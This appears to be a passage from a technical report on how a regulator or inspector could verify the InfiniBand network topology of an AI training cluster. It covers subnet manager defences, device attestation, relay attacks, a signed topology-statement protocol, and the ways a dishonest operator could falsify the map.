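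When the operator turns on the management packet firewall, the adapter's firmware prevents the server from sending or receiving subnet management packets, so a tenant can't impersonate the subnet manager. NVIDIA recommends the firewall for every server that does not run a subnet manager. Turning it on or off takes one command, so the operator also has to lock the setting if tenants have root access. An inspector's machine would need an exemption from the firewall.

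The static topology file addresses false GUIDs directly. Its entries have the six fields shown earlier for the link between Switch 1 and adapter B, ending with the neighbour's type and the intended state of the link. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook* gives examples such as this one:

`0xb83fd2030080302e,26,0xf452140300280040,1,Any,Active`

During each sweep, the subnet manager compares the devices' replies with the file. If it finds an unlisted device, it notifies UFM and ignores or isolates the device. Because the file shows which port each GUID belongs to, the subnet manager can disable a duplicate without touching the original.

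The file's value as evidence depends on where its contents came from. The operator writes and maintains it, and an administrator can edit it by hand or have UFM generate a first version from the running fabric. If UFM generates it, any false GUID already in the fabric becomes the expected one. All seven sample entries in the runbook also give the neighbour's type as "Any", so checking against them would not detect a switch posing as an adapter.

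| Defence | Outsider with a new device | Tenant with root access | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_Key at level 2 | Blocks requests without the key | Blocks requests to other customers' devices | No protection, as the operator has the keys |
| Duplicate-GUID detection | Isolates the copy and the original | The same, so a tenant can disrupt others | No protection if the original is elsewhere |
| List of allowed subnet managers | Blocks takeover by an unlisted GUID | The same | No protection, as the operator writes the list |
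| Firewall on management packets | No effect on the outsider's own adapter | Blocks false subnet managers if the setting is locked | No protection, as the operator can turn it off |
| Static topology file | Keeps an unlisted device off the fabric | Catches a changed GUID | No protection, as the operator writes the file |

Oracle says it uses most of these measures together on its clusters of NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Its subnet manager runs at the highest priority, gives every switch and adapter its own key, replaces those keys daily, and requires an SM_Key for any handover to another subnet manager. Device keys might not protect the fabric while the subnet manager is down, so Oracle also turns on the firewall in every customer's adapters and locks it with a private key before giving the customer the server.

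Oracle checks GUIDs against a static topology file built from factory records. Staff who assemble its racks record the GUID of every switch and adapter during testing. Oracle's control software generates the file from these records and the planned cabling, and updates it when Oracle replaces hardware. If a port reports an unexpected GUID, the subnet manager disables that link.

This looks like a sound defence against tenants, though Oracle reports no results from attempts to break it. Oracle's factory records would be more useful to a verifier than a file generated from the live fabric. If the rack's assembler sent the records straight to the verifier before delivery, the operator could not secretly change them later. But the operator could still copy a recorded GUID onto a substitute adapter, so the records would show which GUIDs to expect but not whether they were still on the original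 hardware.

A verifier can't assume that any of these defences is on. In the same June 2026 post, NVIDIA said that InfiniBand's security features "remain underutilized" and introduced profiles that configure many of them with one click. Two of the three profiles are for clouds with several tenants. The third has only a basic configuration and is for single-tenant clusters, which would include an AI developer's own training cluster. UFM can also check a fabric's security and produce a report. According to NVIDIA's *IB Security Verification REST API*, the check examines configuration files and, optionally, partitions, so an adapter with a false GUID could pass it.

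### Device certificates

A stronger remedy would give each device a private key that its owner can't copy. NVIDIA's recent adapters already have one. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 among the devices that support the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard by which a hardware component proves its identity and reports measurements of its firmware.

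The exchange resembles the remote attestation of a whole machine. The device supplies a certificate from its manufacturer, then signs a nonce and its measurements. The certificate proves little without the signature, because it is public and another device could present a copy. ConnectX-7 adapters could at first supply certificates but not answer challenges or report measurements, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* for the firmware release that introduced SPDM on them. NVIDIA now publishes expected measurements for all three generations, according to its *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*.

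A ConnectX-8 signs hashes of its firmware and configuration, several version numbers, and a record of whether anyone has used a debug token on it. These tokens can permit debugging firmware, so a verifier should reject a card that has one in use. The signed measurements would expose most doctored firmware if the verifier trusts NVIDIA, which issues the certificates and publishes the expected values to compare them against.

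NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* does not list the GUID among the card's measurements. Most of the listed measurements have a published reference value for each firmware release, so they must be identical on many cards and can't contain a number unique to one. A hash of the "instance-based hardware configuration" has no published value and might cover the GUID, but the list does not specify what the hash covers. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* has the same gap. Both generations can report an identifier for the individual device in a record about debug tokens, but neither list links that identifier to the GUID.

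The certificate and the GUID also reach the verifier by different routes. The SPDM exchange goes through the server's baseboard management controller, a small computer on the main board that administrators use for remote maintenance. The GUID travels over InfiniBand to the subnet manager. An inspector could have 4,608 valid certificates and a map of 4,608 GUIDs, but no cryptographic evidence of which certificate belongs to which GUID, or even that the two lists describe the same adapters.

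The manufacturer could write the GUID into the device's certificate, so that a later change would cause a mismatch. Or new firmware could sign the current GUID together with the verifier's nonce. This might work on adapters already in use, but it would prove only what the GUID is now, so the verifier would need a record from an earlier inspection to detect a change. In both cases, the signed answer should return over InfiniBand, along the path that the subnet manager chose for its query. An ECDSA P-384 signature, the type NVIDIA uses in its GB200 switch trays, is 96 bytes long, and a management packet has 64 bytes for data. Each answer would take at least two packets, which is a small load even on a large fabric.

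The verifier could then count device keys instead of GUIDs. An operator could still give an adapter a new GUID, but could no longer pass it off as a different adapter. Switch 1 also could not invent adapter C, because it would not have C's private key.

### Matching reports from both ends of a link

Device certificates identify the devices but not the cables between them. For that, each device could sign a report of its neighbour, and the verifier could accept a link only if the reports from both ends match. NVIDIA's lists of adapter measurements include nothing about neighbours, so this would need new firmware. One workable design is as follows:

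1. The verifier sends a nonce, *n*, which the subnet manager distributes to every device.
2. Each device sends its identity, port number and a fresh random number across each cable, in a message that genuine switches do not forward.
3. Each device signs a report of what it sent and what it received.
4. The subnet manager collects the reports, and the verifier compares each pair.

For a link between port *i* of device *a* and port *j* of device *b*, where *r* stands for the random numbers, the two reports are:

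$$R_a = \text{Sign}_a(n, a, i, r_a, b, j, r_b)$$

$$R_b = \text{Sign}_b(n, b, j, r_b, a, i, r_a)$$

In the example, Switch 1 would sign that its port 2 leads to port 1 of adapter B, and B would sign that its port 1 leads to port 2 of Switch 1. If B were really connected to another switch, the reports would conflict. A switch could list all its ports in one signed report, so the earlier fabric of 4,608 adapter ports and 100 switches would need about 4,700 signatures per inspection.

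NVIDIA already has a per-link key, the N2N_Key, for messages that devices exchange directly, such as those for adaptive routing. It would not work here because it is another access token that the subnet manager sets, so an operator with the subnet manager's files could impersonate the device at either end of the link.

Signed reports are better at proving that a device is present than at proving that no others are. An undeclared adapter will not send a report unprompted, and a tampered-with switch could omit the adapter and report its port as down. The best evidence that a port is empty is therefore a complete port list signed by a switch with genuine firmware. Switches matter more than adapters because one switch can hide everything that the subnet manager reaches only through it.

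NVIDIA's attestation document, though, lists no InfiniBand switch chips. Version 5.0, from March 2026, covers the three ConnectX generations, the BlueField-3 network processor and the NVLink 6 switch chip. NVIDIA's *Document Revision History* shows that version 6.0 followed. That version's list of supported devices, in *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0*, adds only the "eRoT", an external security chip that measures another component's firmware.

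The switch manuals show the same difference. NVIDIA's *Attestation* chapter for NVLink switches (March 2026) covers both SPDM and the TPM, while its chapter of the same name for InfiniBand switches (June 2026) covers only the TPM. An InfiniBand switch chip may have a device key that NVIDIA has not documented, or an external security chip could supply one. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the use of an external chip for the NVLink switch's firmware in GB200 switch trays. Based on the available documents, though, a verifier can get an SPDM identity from the adapter at the end of an InfiniBand link but not from the switch chip.

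### Relays

Even if every switch and adapter could sign, two matching reports would not prove that a single cable joins the devices. Suppose the operator inserts a hidden box between Switch 1 and adapter B that passes every identity message along unchanged. Switch 1 and B each receive the other's genuine message and sign an accurate report of it. The nonce is fresh and the random numbers match, so the map shows a direct link, although the signal went through a box that could also connect undeclared machines, or through a long line to another building.

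This relay attack needs no stolen keys or doctored firmware, because genuine devices produce all the signatures. A similar attack on today's SPDM arrangement would be easier. A doctored management controller could forward the verifier's nonce to a genuine adapter in another server and return that adapter's signed answer as if it were local. That is another reason to send the answers over InfiniBand.

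Timing can limit the distance over which a relay works. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fibre, so a line to a building 10 kilometres away would add 100 microseconds to a round trip. A hidden box in the same room is harder to detect. Oracle puts the delay of an InfiniBand switch at about 500 nanoseconds, roughly the time light takes to cross 100 metres of fibre. If the box were as fast as that switch, the verifier would have to detect an extra microsecond per round trip. The time firmware takes to answer management queries probably varies by more than this, so the link hardware would have to do the timing.

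The two devices could also use their exchange of messages to agree on a secret key, then encrypt everything they later send over the link. The hidden box could still carry their traffic but could not read it or add packets from other machines. The verifier would know that only those two devices were using the link, but not how long the link was.

Without precise timing or encryption, inspectors would have to follow some of the cables by hand. If 1% of the 9,216 cables in a 4,608-GPU fabric had hidden boxes, checking 300 cables at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one box. If there were only one box, the chance would be about 3%. A single box gives the machines behind it at most one link's bandwidth, which they share with the declared adapter. An operator adding thousands of hidden GPUs to a conventional training run would therefore need many boxes, and random checks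 would probably find one. The checks would be much weaker against a training method that rarely exchanges data, because a few links might then be enough.

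## Composing and signing a topology statement

Even if every device answers truthfully, an outside party cannot rely on the answers until the subnet manager puts them in a statement that the operator cannot alter unnoticed. Neither OpenSM's manual nor NVIDIA's guides to UFM's topology functions document a signed export. Debian's copy of the manual page, *opensm*, lists options that control which files OpenSM writes and where, but none that sign a file. NVIDIA's *Topology Compare REST API* describes how UFM generates a topology file on request, and its *Links REST API* describes how UFM returns link records as structured text, but neither output includes a signature. In NVIDIA's *NDT Plugin REST API*, a SHA-1 hash accompanies each topology file that an administrator uploads to UFM. The hash catches a damaged upload, but anyone who edits the file can calculate a new one.

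There doesn't appear to be a standard for attesting a network's topology either. The closest proposal, *Trusted Path Routing* (Birkholz, Voit and colleagues, 2025), is for internet routers. It suggests that neighbouring routers exchange "Stamped Passports", each containing a verifier's recent verdict on the router and a fresh TPM quote. A router adds a link to the "Trusted Topology" only if it accepts its neighbour's passport, and sensitive traffic stays on those links. The scheme doesn't produce a signed map for an outsider. The July 2025 draft was also unfinished, with one section containing only the word "foo", and it expired in January 2026.

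A related effort at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, aimed to provide assurance about the path that traffic takes, according to Internet Society's *Network Attestation for Secure Routing (nasr)*. *nasr* (2025), a summary of the March 2025 session, reports that participants did not agree on the need for the work and that the responsible director declined to form a working group. Participants also discussed a limit of existing methods, which can show that a packet passed through a device but not that it avoided one. A topology statement has a similar difficulty showing that there are no undeclared cables.

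### Roles

The IETF does have a general vocabulary for remote attestation. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define a set of roles without prescribing a protocol. The IETF published the document as RFC 9334. Its roles fit a topology attestation as follows:

| Role in RFC 9334 | Who would fill it |
|---|---|
| Attester, which produces the evidence | The signer: the subnet manager and its machine's security chip |
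| Endorser, which vouches for the attester's hardware | The maker of the security chip or switch |
| Reference value provider, which publishes acceptable measurements | NVIDIA, or an auditor that has examined a build of OpenSM |
| Verifier, which appraises the evidence | An inspectorate or technical agency |
| Relying party, which acts on the result | A regulator or treaty partner, possibly the same body as the verifier |

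The architecture also covers devices with many parts. In a large router, for example, a "lead Attester" in the main slot gathers evidence from the other slots, adds "Evidence about the layout of the whole composite device", and sends everything to the verifier. A subnet manager could do the same for a fabric, but at present it would have only the layout to send, because the adapters' signed measurements go to their servers' management controllers.

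The fit is also worse because a subnet manager has to rely on what the fabric reports about itself. Birkholz and colleagues require a collection method that prevents the thing being examined from giving false information to the component examining it. A TPM-based machine approximates this by measuring each piece of code before running it.

### An illustrative protocol

The following illustrative design assumes that the verifier has already registered the signer's public key and knows which fabric it belongs to.

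1. The verifier sends a nonce and notes the time on its own clock.
2. The subnet manager starts a heavy sweep and waits for it to finish.
3. It writes one record for each device, link and forwarding table, puts the records in a fixed order, and hashes them into a single value.
4. The signer combines that value with the nonce, the time and the sweep number, then signs a hash of the combination.
5. The security chip produces a quote of the machine's boot measurements that includes the same hash.
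6. The operator forwards the statement, the signature, the quote and the certificates to the verifier, with either the full records or a summary.
7. The verifier checks the certificates, compares the measurements with reference values, recalculates the hash, and confirms that the nonce is its own and the sweep number is higher than the last one.

OpenSM can already do the second step, since it starts a heavy sweep when it receives a HUP signal. Signing the latest file on disk instead would be a mistake. A configuration file distributed by AlmaLinux includes an option to save OpenSM's records after every light sweep. Light sweeps skip the adapters, so a file written seconds ago could contain answers from the adapters that are a week old.

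In step 7, the certificates should lead from the security chip to a manufacturer that the verifier trusts. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes such a chain for a switch tray. NVIDIA's root authority certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies a factory authority, which certifies the key the TPM uses to sign quotes.

### The records and the digest

The signer and the verifier must get the same hash from the same map, so the format can't leave any choices open. UFM's current output would not do. NVIDIA's sample responses give a link's width as "4x" in one place and "IB_4x" in another, and the cable data include a temperature, which would change the hash whenever a plug warmed up. A compact binary record avoids both problems. The record for the link between Switch 1 and adapter B in the example fabric might look like this, with invented values for the serial number and sweep:

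| Field | Bytes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Record type | 1 | Link |
| Lower GUID, port, device type | 8 + 1 + 1 | 51, port 2, switch |
| Higher GUID, port, device type | 8 + 1 + 1 | B1, port 1, adapter |
| Link state | 1 | Active |
| Width in use and supported | 2 | 4x, 4x |
| Speed per lane in use and supported | 2 | 100, 100 gigabits per second |
| Serial number of the cable or its plug | 16 | MT2601XX00017 |
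| Sweep in which the far end last replied | 8 | 8,412 |
| Random salt | 16 | New for each statement |

Placing the lower GUID first gives each cable only one possible record, whichever end the subnet manager reached it from. The serial number, which UFM already reports for many links, would help the verifier notice a replaced cable. The salt supports partial disclosure, as explained below. A record takes 66 bytes, so the 9,216 cables of a 4,608-GPU fabric fill about 0.6 megabytes. The forwarding tables of its 100 switches would add roughly another half megabyte.

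The hash that the signer signs, or digest, is:

$$d = H(v \,\|\, n \,\|\, g \,\|\, s \,\|\, t \,\|\, c \,\|\, M \,\|\, d_{\text{prev}})$$

Every item has a fixed length, because otherwise two different statements could produce the same string of bytes. For the example fabric, the statement could read:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Format version | 1 |
| *n* | Verifier's nonce | 9f3c… |
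| *g* | GUID of the port from which the subnet manager explored | A1 |
| *s* | Sweep number | 8,412 |
| *t* | Time on the signer's clock | 10:00:04 UTC, 12 November 2026 |
| *c* | Hash of the subnet manager's settings | 70d2… |
| *M* | Hash of all records (5 devices, 5 links, 2 forwarding tables) | 4be0… |
| *d*<sub>prev</sub> | Digest of the previous statement | c27a… |

The port GUID matters because OpenSM attaches to one port and ignores any other fabric connected to the same machine. The settings show whether the operator has used a route file or adaptive routing, so a verifier would want to see the settings themselves as well as their hash.

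Two signatures then cover the digest, where *k* is the signer's key for topology statements and *a* is the security chip's key for quotes:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k(d) \qquad Q = \text{Sign}_a(\text{PCRs},\, d)$$

Putting *d* inside the quote ties the report about the machine to this particular map.

### Freshness and replay

The nonce prevents the operator from sending last month's statement, but it does not prove that the records inside are new. Birkholz and colleagues make this point about attestation in general: a nonce shows when the attester signed a value, which may be long after it collected it. They give a test that works without synchronised clocks. Applied to a topology statement, it becomes:

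$$\text{age} \le (t_{\text{received}} - t_{\text{nonce}}) + (t_{\text{signed}} - t_{\text{swept}})$$

The verifier measures the first difference on its own clock and takes the second from the signer. Suppose the verifier sends the nonce at 10:00:00 and receives the statement at 10:00:09. If the signer used a sweep that began 50 seconds before it signed, a record could be up to 59 seconds old. In the protocol above, the sweep starts only after the nonce arrives, so the limit is nine seconds. Both limits hold only if the signer's code does what the verifier expects, which is one reason to measure the code.

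An operator could also use those nine seconds to hide an undeclared rack. The nonce reaches the signer through the operator's own network, so a script could hold it back, shut down the ports that lead to the rack, let the sweep run, and then restore the connection. A shorter deadline would not help much against a script.

A continuous record would be a better defence. The signer could produce a statement every few minutes without waiting for a nonce, and another after each heavy sweep triggered by a change. Each statement includes the previous digest, so the operator can't remove one without breaking the chain. The record would then show if hundreds of ports went down just before each inspection. The operator could avoid this by stopping the signer and letting another subnet manager run the fabric for a while, but that would leave a gap in the record. Restarting the machine would also leave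 some evidence, because a TPM 2.0 quote includes counts of resets and restarts. Birkholz and colleagues use these counts as part of their routers' proof of freshness. The verifier would have to decide in advance how many gaps to accept, because servers also restart for ordinary maintenance.

When the active subnet manager fails and a standby takes over, the chain has to continue under a different key. The verifier should therefore register the keys of all permitted standbys at the start, and the new signer's first statement should include the old signer's last digest.

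An operator with several fabrics at one site could also cheat by moving a group of servers from one fabric to another between inspections. Sending every signer a nonce at the same moment would make this harder. RFC 9334 also allows for "epoch IDs", which a distributor periodically sends out for many attesters to share. These need less bookkeeping but are riskier here because an operator that delays them can make old evidence pass as current.

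### How often to sign

The chain will contain many innocent changes. If 3% of a fabric's 9,216 cables needed replacing each year (an illustrative rate), technicians would replace one about every 32 hours, or about 70 during a three-month training run. Each replacement changes the map at least twice, when the link goes down and when it returns. Faulty adapters and rebooting servers would add more changes. A verifier that accepted only one hash would therefore soon reject accurate statements.

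It would do better to apply rules to the differences. A new serial number on a link between the same two ports needs no explanation. A new adapter GUID should match a repair notice, while a new switch or a cable to an unlisted device justifies a question or a visit. UFM already runs similar periodic comparisons, and NVIDIA's sample list of them shows reports five minutes apart. At that rate the signer would produce 288 statements a day, but it would need to store only the changed records and a short header for each statement.

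UFM's master topology would be a poor basis for these rules, because the operator controls it. According to NVIDIA's *Topology Compare* (2026), one setting determines how long a topology must be stable before UFM makes it the new master. The verifier needs its own copy, which it updates only after accepting a change.

### Full map or summary

A verifier would find the full map most useful, but an operator may object to sharing it because it reveals the cluster's size and layout, and perhaps which parts are idle or under repair. It could also help an attacker choose a target. One compromise is for the operator to send the map to one verifier, receive a signed result, and show that result to several governments. Birkholz and colleagues call this the "passport model".

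Alternatively, the signer could calculate and send only a summary, such as the number of endpoints, the size of the largest connected group, and the total bandwidth. For the example fabric, these would be three adapters, one group of three, and 1,200 gigabits per second if every adapter link runs at 400. A yes-or-no answer would reveal even less. At NVIDIA's rating for its Rubin servers, the 10^20 threshold in Executive Order 14110 corresponds to about 5,714 GPUs, so the signer could report only whether any connected group had more adapter ports than that. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI chips. A secure processor next to each chip would supply detailed claims that others could combine into a simpler one, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact total.

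A summary can mislead even when its figures are correct. If a single cable joins two fabrics of 4,608 GPUs each, the largest group doubles to 9,216 GPUs while the total bandwidth barely changes. That might be a serious violation or a connection too slow for ordinary training, and a verifier can't tell which from these figures. Bisection bandwidth, the capacity between two halves of the network, would be more informative. The verifier also can't check a summary against a list of declared racks.

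A Merkle tree allows the operator to send a summary now and prove individual details later. The signer hashes every record separately, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value remains:

$$L_i = H(0 \,\|\, r_i) \qquad N = H(1 \,\|\, N_{\text{left}} \,\|\, N_{\text{right}})$$

Here *r* is a record, *L* is its hash, and *N* is the hash of two neighbouring values. The final value, or root, is *M* in the digest. The digits 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. To reveal one link, the operator sends its record and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier uses them to compute the root and check it against the signed one. A 4,608-GPU fabric has about 14,000 records for devices, links and forwarding tables, so the proof needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes with SHA-256.

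The salt is necessary because these proofs contain hashes of records that the operator has not revealed. Without the salt, someone who knew the range of GUIDs in a shipment could guess a neighbouring record's contents and check the guess against its hash.

The main advantage for the verifier is that the operator has to commit to the whole map before it learns which links an inspector will examine. The inspector can then pick a cable in the data centre, ask for its record, and compare the two. At least some checks should start from a cable, because starting from map entries tests whether listed links exist but never reveals a link that the map omits.

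Because the records are sorted by GUID, the operator can also show that a device is missing from the tree. Suppose an inspector finds an adapter in another building and asks whether it was in last week's map. If it wasn't, the operator can show this by revealing the two neighbouring device records between which its GUID would fall.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A topology statement can pass every check in the protocol and still be false, because the signer can't detect an adapter with a false GUID. An operator could also connect the genuine signer to a small decoy fabric while an ordinary subnet manager runs the real one. The statement would still pass, since the nonce would be fresh and the software approved. Only evidence that ties the map to particular equipment, such as device keys or a site visit, would expose the decoy.

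A signature also doesn't show that the list is complete. The Merkle root proves that nobody has added or removed a record since the signer calculated it, and the record count proves only that the list is internally consistent. If a switch reports an active port as down, the same omission will appear in the records, the count and the root. Much the same happens when a cable leads to equipment that the subnet manager doesn't manage.

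The verifier may also be wrong about which program used the key. A signature made with *k* shows only that something had access to *k*. The quote doesn't identify the program either, because a TPM doesn't check the digest it receives. On a machine whose boot measurements are all approved, an administrator could write a false map, calculate its digest, and ask the TPM to include it in a genuine quote.

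### Tying the key to the subnet manager

Keeping the key inside the TPM prevents copying, but an administrator could still ask the TPM to use it. The TPM should therefore permit the key's use only when certain registers hold the values that approved software produces.

Measured boot supplies those values if it covers the subnet manager and its settings as well as the earlier stages. If the operator boots a doctored version, the final values differ and the TPM will not use the key. In a related technique called sealing, the TPM encrypts a secret, such as a signing key, and decrypts it only if the registers match. The decrypted key then enters the machine's memory, where it is faster to use but easier to steal.

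In both cases, the TPM checks the state of the machine and not the identity of the program making the request. If the approved system lets an administrator log in and run commands, those commands run with the right register values. Designers have several ways to close this gap:

- They can build a system image with no login and no software besides the subnet manager and what it needs.
- The subnet manager can unseal the key early and then extend a register, so that no later program can unseal it until the machine restarts. An administrator must still be unable to read the subnet manager's memory.
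- The signer can run in an isolated environment with its own key and measurements, which the rest of the machine can't read or change.

The last option helps only if the code that builds the map also runs in isolation. Otherwise, the signer will sign whatever map an ordinary program sends it. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases even a device's owner must be unable to modify or extract its attestation keys, and a cluster's operator is such an owner.

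Boot measurements also do not change if someone takes over the subnet manager after it has started. The subnet manager reads replies from adapters that the operator controls, and a reply that exploited a bug in OpenSM's packet handling could give the operator control of the approved program, including its access to the key. A smaller program with fewer features would be safer, but a production subnet manager needs many of those features.

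Any key kept on the operator's premises is also at risk of physical attack. Petrie and colleagues propose putting their chips in an enclosure that erases the private key if anyone tampers with it. Ordinary servers and switches generally lack this protection.

A software update changes the hash, so the old condition would stop the new version from using the key. The verifier can register a new key for each version, or the condition can accept any version that a named authority has signed. That authority must not be the operator, who could otherwise approve a doctored version. A TPM can sign a description of a key, including the condition for its use, and the verifier should check this description before registering the key.

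### Reference values for the code and the cluster

To judge the measurements, the verifier needs a trustworthy list of expected values. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoRIM, a common format for such lists. A manifest can contain a component's expected measurements and public keys, and its author can sign the whole file. Revision 11 of the format, published in July 2026, was still a draft.

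NVIDIA uses CoRIM for its adapters' expected measurements and describes itself as both endorser and reference value provider for its network devices. Its device list does not include the subnet manager. An auditor could compile OpenSM's public source code and publish the hash of the resulting program, provided that others compiling the same source got an identical program. For NVIDIA's own version, the verifier would depend on NVIDIA to publish the values and explain what the code does.

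CoRIM could also describe the hardware that the verifier should expect. The company that assembled a cluster can list its components in a "membership" entry. For the example fabric, the entry could state that the cluster consists of Switch 1, Switch 2 and adapters A, B and C. A verifier could compare the signed map with this list, which would be stronger evidence than a static topology file written by the operator.

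The entry could not describe the cabling, however. These relationships, which the draft calls topological, express which component belongs to which and must not form loops. The two cables between Switch 1 and Switch 2 form a loop, as do the many paths between leaf and spine switches in a real cluster. The draft permits extensions, so an industry group could define an entry for cables, with the two GUIDs and port numbers from the link record above. Verifiers would have to support it only if they had agreed to a profile (a set of additional rules) that required it.

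## Signing from a server that the operator controls

The easiest place to put the signer is the server that already runs the subnet manager. That server has the topology map and spare processing power, so it would need only new software. But it belongs to the operator, whose administrators can change every program and file on it.

### The usual deployments

The simplest deployment is OpenSM on a Linux server with an InfiniBand adapter. The manual page *opensm(8) InfiniBand subnet manager and administration (SM/SA)* describes default settings meant for clusters of up to a few hundred nodes. OpenSM keeps its configuration, logs and cached management keys in ordinary system directories, where anyone with root access can read and change them. It also has a control console, off by default, whose network versions require no password. An operator that turned one on could give people without root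 access some control over the subnet manager.

Operators of larger clusters can use UFM, which they can install directly on a server or in a container. NVIDIA says version 6.25.1 added support for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. A container separates a program from others on the same server, but the server's root account can still access what is inside it. In NVIDIA's *Installing UFM on Docker Container*, the installer uses a directory on the host for UFM's files, and NVIDIA's runbook gives a single command that opens a shell inside the running container.

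NVIDIA has since added an option to run UFM's processes without root access when UFM is installed directly on a server. This limits the damage if an attacker exploits a bug in UFM, but it doesn't restrict the server's own administrator. NVIDIA's *Installing UFM as an Un-Privileged User* describes a container installation with a similar limit, since it still needs root access for a one-time preparation.

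The UFM appliance is also a server. NVIDIA lists generation 4.5 as a rack unit with two 400-gigabit InfiniBand adapters and secure boot, and sells the UFM software separately. The customer has the root password, which one step of the secure boot instructions requires.

Most operators would also want a standby. NVIDIA's *High Availability* pairs two appliances, and two ordinary servers can work the same way. According to NVIDIA, the standby receives a copy of everything in UFM's data directory, including logs, databases and configuration. If the signer kept its key there as an ordinary file, the key would be unintentionally copied to the standby.

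UFM also has a monitoring mode, in which subnet managers on the switches manage the fabric. In all the other arrangements, the operator controls the root account, the configuration files and the management keys. In NVIDIA's runbook, an administrator generates the SM_Key at a root prompt and pastes it into a configuration file. The files that hold the devices' M_Keys are on the same machine.

### What root access allows

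An administrator with root access could falsify a topology statement in several ways. OpenSM's source code is public, so a programmer could build a version that leaves out every device behind a chosen switch. The administrator may not need to change the main program, because UFM starts any subnet manager plugins named in its configuration file. A verifier that checked only the main program's hash would miss code added this way.

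Editing the subnet manager's output takes less skill. If the subnet manager writes its map to disk for a separate program to sign, an administrator can change the file first. Copying the signing key would do more lasting damage, because the administrator could then sign any map on any computer, with any date, and leave no record of the signature on the original server.

The operator can also leave the code, the output and the key alone and give the subnet manager a fabric that does not exist. Voltaire, an InfiniBand company, developed a simulator called ibsim for testing and debugging subnet management software. OpenSM works with ibsim unmodified, and ibsim answers its management packets in place of real devices. The simulator reads the fabric's layout from a text file, which can come from a snapshot of a real cluster. It can also drop packets at random and simulate links going up and down.

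These features are sensible in a test tool, but they would also help a dishonest operator. A genuine copy of OpenSM would sweep the simulated fabric, assign LIDs, calculate routes and produce a complete, internally consistent map. If the layout came from a real snapshot with one block of 72 servers removed, the remaining GUIDs and cables would match equipment that an inspector could find in the building. The record could also include a believable number of faults.

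As with any decoy fabric, the operator would need a second subnet manager for the real cluster and would have to keep the two maps consistent whenever somebody replaced an adapter. This is much more trouble than editing a file, so it is worthwhile only when the verifier requires unmodified code and a protected key.

### An accountable declaration

On an unprotected server, the signature shows only that someone with access to the operator's key signed these exact records. It is a declaration the operator can be held to, much like a signed tax return. It does little against deceit but helps with errors and later denials.

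The signature check fails if a file is damaged in transit. If each site had its own key, the check would also reveal that an employee had sent the wrong cluster's map. An outsider can't forge a statement without stealing the key.

More importantly, the signature keeps the operator from later denying what it reported. Suppose an operator signs a map with 4,608 adapter ports in March, and an inspector counts 5,184 in June, a difference that matches the ports on one block of 72 servers. The operator can't claim that it reported the larger number in March or that the regulator altered the file. It has to show when it added the servers or admit that the March statement was false. If it has been signing a chain of statements, the servers should appear in the chain on the day they were connected.

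How much a signed statement deters cheating depends on the penalty for lying and the chance of discovery. Signing can raise that chance slightly, because an employee who knows the real layout could give the verifier specific details to check against the signed record. If nobody inspects the cluster or discloses its real layout, the signature adds no deterrent.

A few rules would make the declaration harder to disown:

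- The operator registers the key in the company's name and is responsible for everything signed with it until it reports the key stolen.
- The verifier records when each statement arrives, since whoever has the key can backdate a signature.
- The operator secures the accounts that can reach the signer.

The last rule is easy to neglect. NVIDIA's runbook lists "123456" as the initial password for UFM's administrator account, with an instruction to change it, and its sample access token is valid for ten years. An operator who kept settings like these could plausibly blame a false map on an intruder.

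The evidence also needs to leave the operator's server promptly. By default, UFM rotates the subnet manager's logs once a day and keeps 15 old files, according to NVIDIA's *Optional Configurations*. An inspector who arrived a month after a disputed statement would probably find no logs from that day. UFM can send log messages to another machine as it produces them, and the verifier could run that machine. An operator with root access could falsify this stream too, but would have to keep two false accounts consistent.

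A declaration can be signed with a key kept off the subnet manager's server. A company officer could review the map and sign it with a key on a smart card, which would make a named person responsible. Nobody could do this every five minutes, so a reasonable compromise is for the server to sign automatically and the officer to sign the latest digest once a week. Because the statements form a chain, the officer's signature would cover all of that week's statements.

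### Three ways to protect the signer

A verifier worried about deception needs some protection against the server's administrator. The table compares three options, assuming that the sealed key and the confidential virtual machine both use a fixed software image with no administrator login.

| Deception | Secure boot on the UFM appliance | Measured boot with a sealed key | Confidential virtual machine |
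|---|---|---|---|
| Altered subnet manager | Possible | Key becomes unusable | Measurement changes |
| Map edited before signing | Possible | Prevented | Prevented |
| Copied signing key | Possible | Requires an attack on the hardware | Requires an attack on the hardware |
| Simulator on the signer's own system | Possible | Prevented | Prevented |
| False fabric beyond the adapter | Possible | Possible | Possible |

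#### Secure boot on the UFM appliance

The appliance already has secure boot, but NVIDIA's instructions leave it under the administrator's control. To enable it, the administrator first adds NVIDIA's public certificate to the machine's list of owner keys, then confirms the addition at a prompt that appears for ten seconds during a restart. The administrator then turns secure boot on from a menu in the remote management system, and can turn it off from the same menu, although NVIDIA advises against this and warns of security issues.

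An operator could therefore turn secure boot off, start a doctored system and turn secure boot back on before an inspection. It might even be able to leave secure boot on, because the tool that adds NVIDIA's certificate can also add the operator's own. The suggested check is a terminal command that prints "SecureBoot enabled". This is enough for administrators checking their own work, but a dishonest administrator could type the same text.

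Even with secure boot on and no extra certificates, Linux normally checks only the early stages of start-up, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the modules it loads. OpenSM is an ordinary program that starts later, so an administrator could replace it without triggering a secure boot error. Running ibsim doesn't require changes to the kernel either. Secure boot on the appliance is still worth having because it supports an honest operator's declaration by making it harder for an intruder to hide malicious code in the kernel, but it does almost nothing to restrain a dishonest operator.

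#### Measured boot with a sealed key

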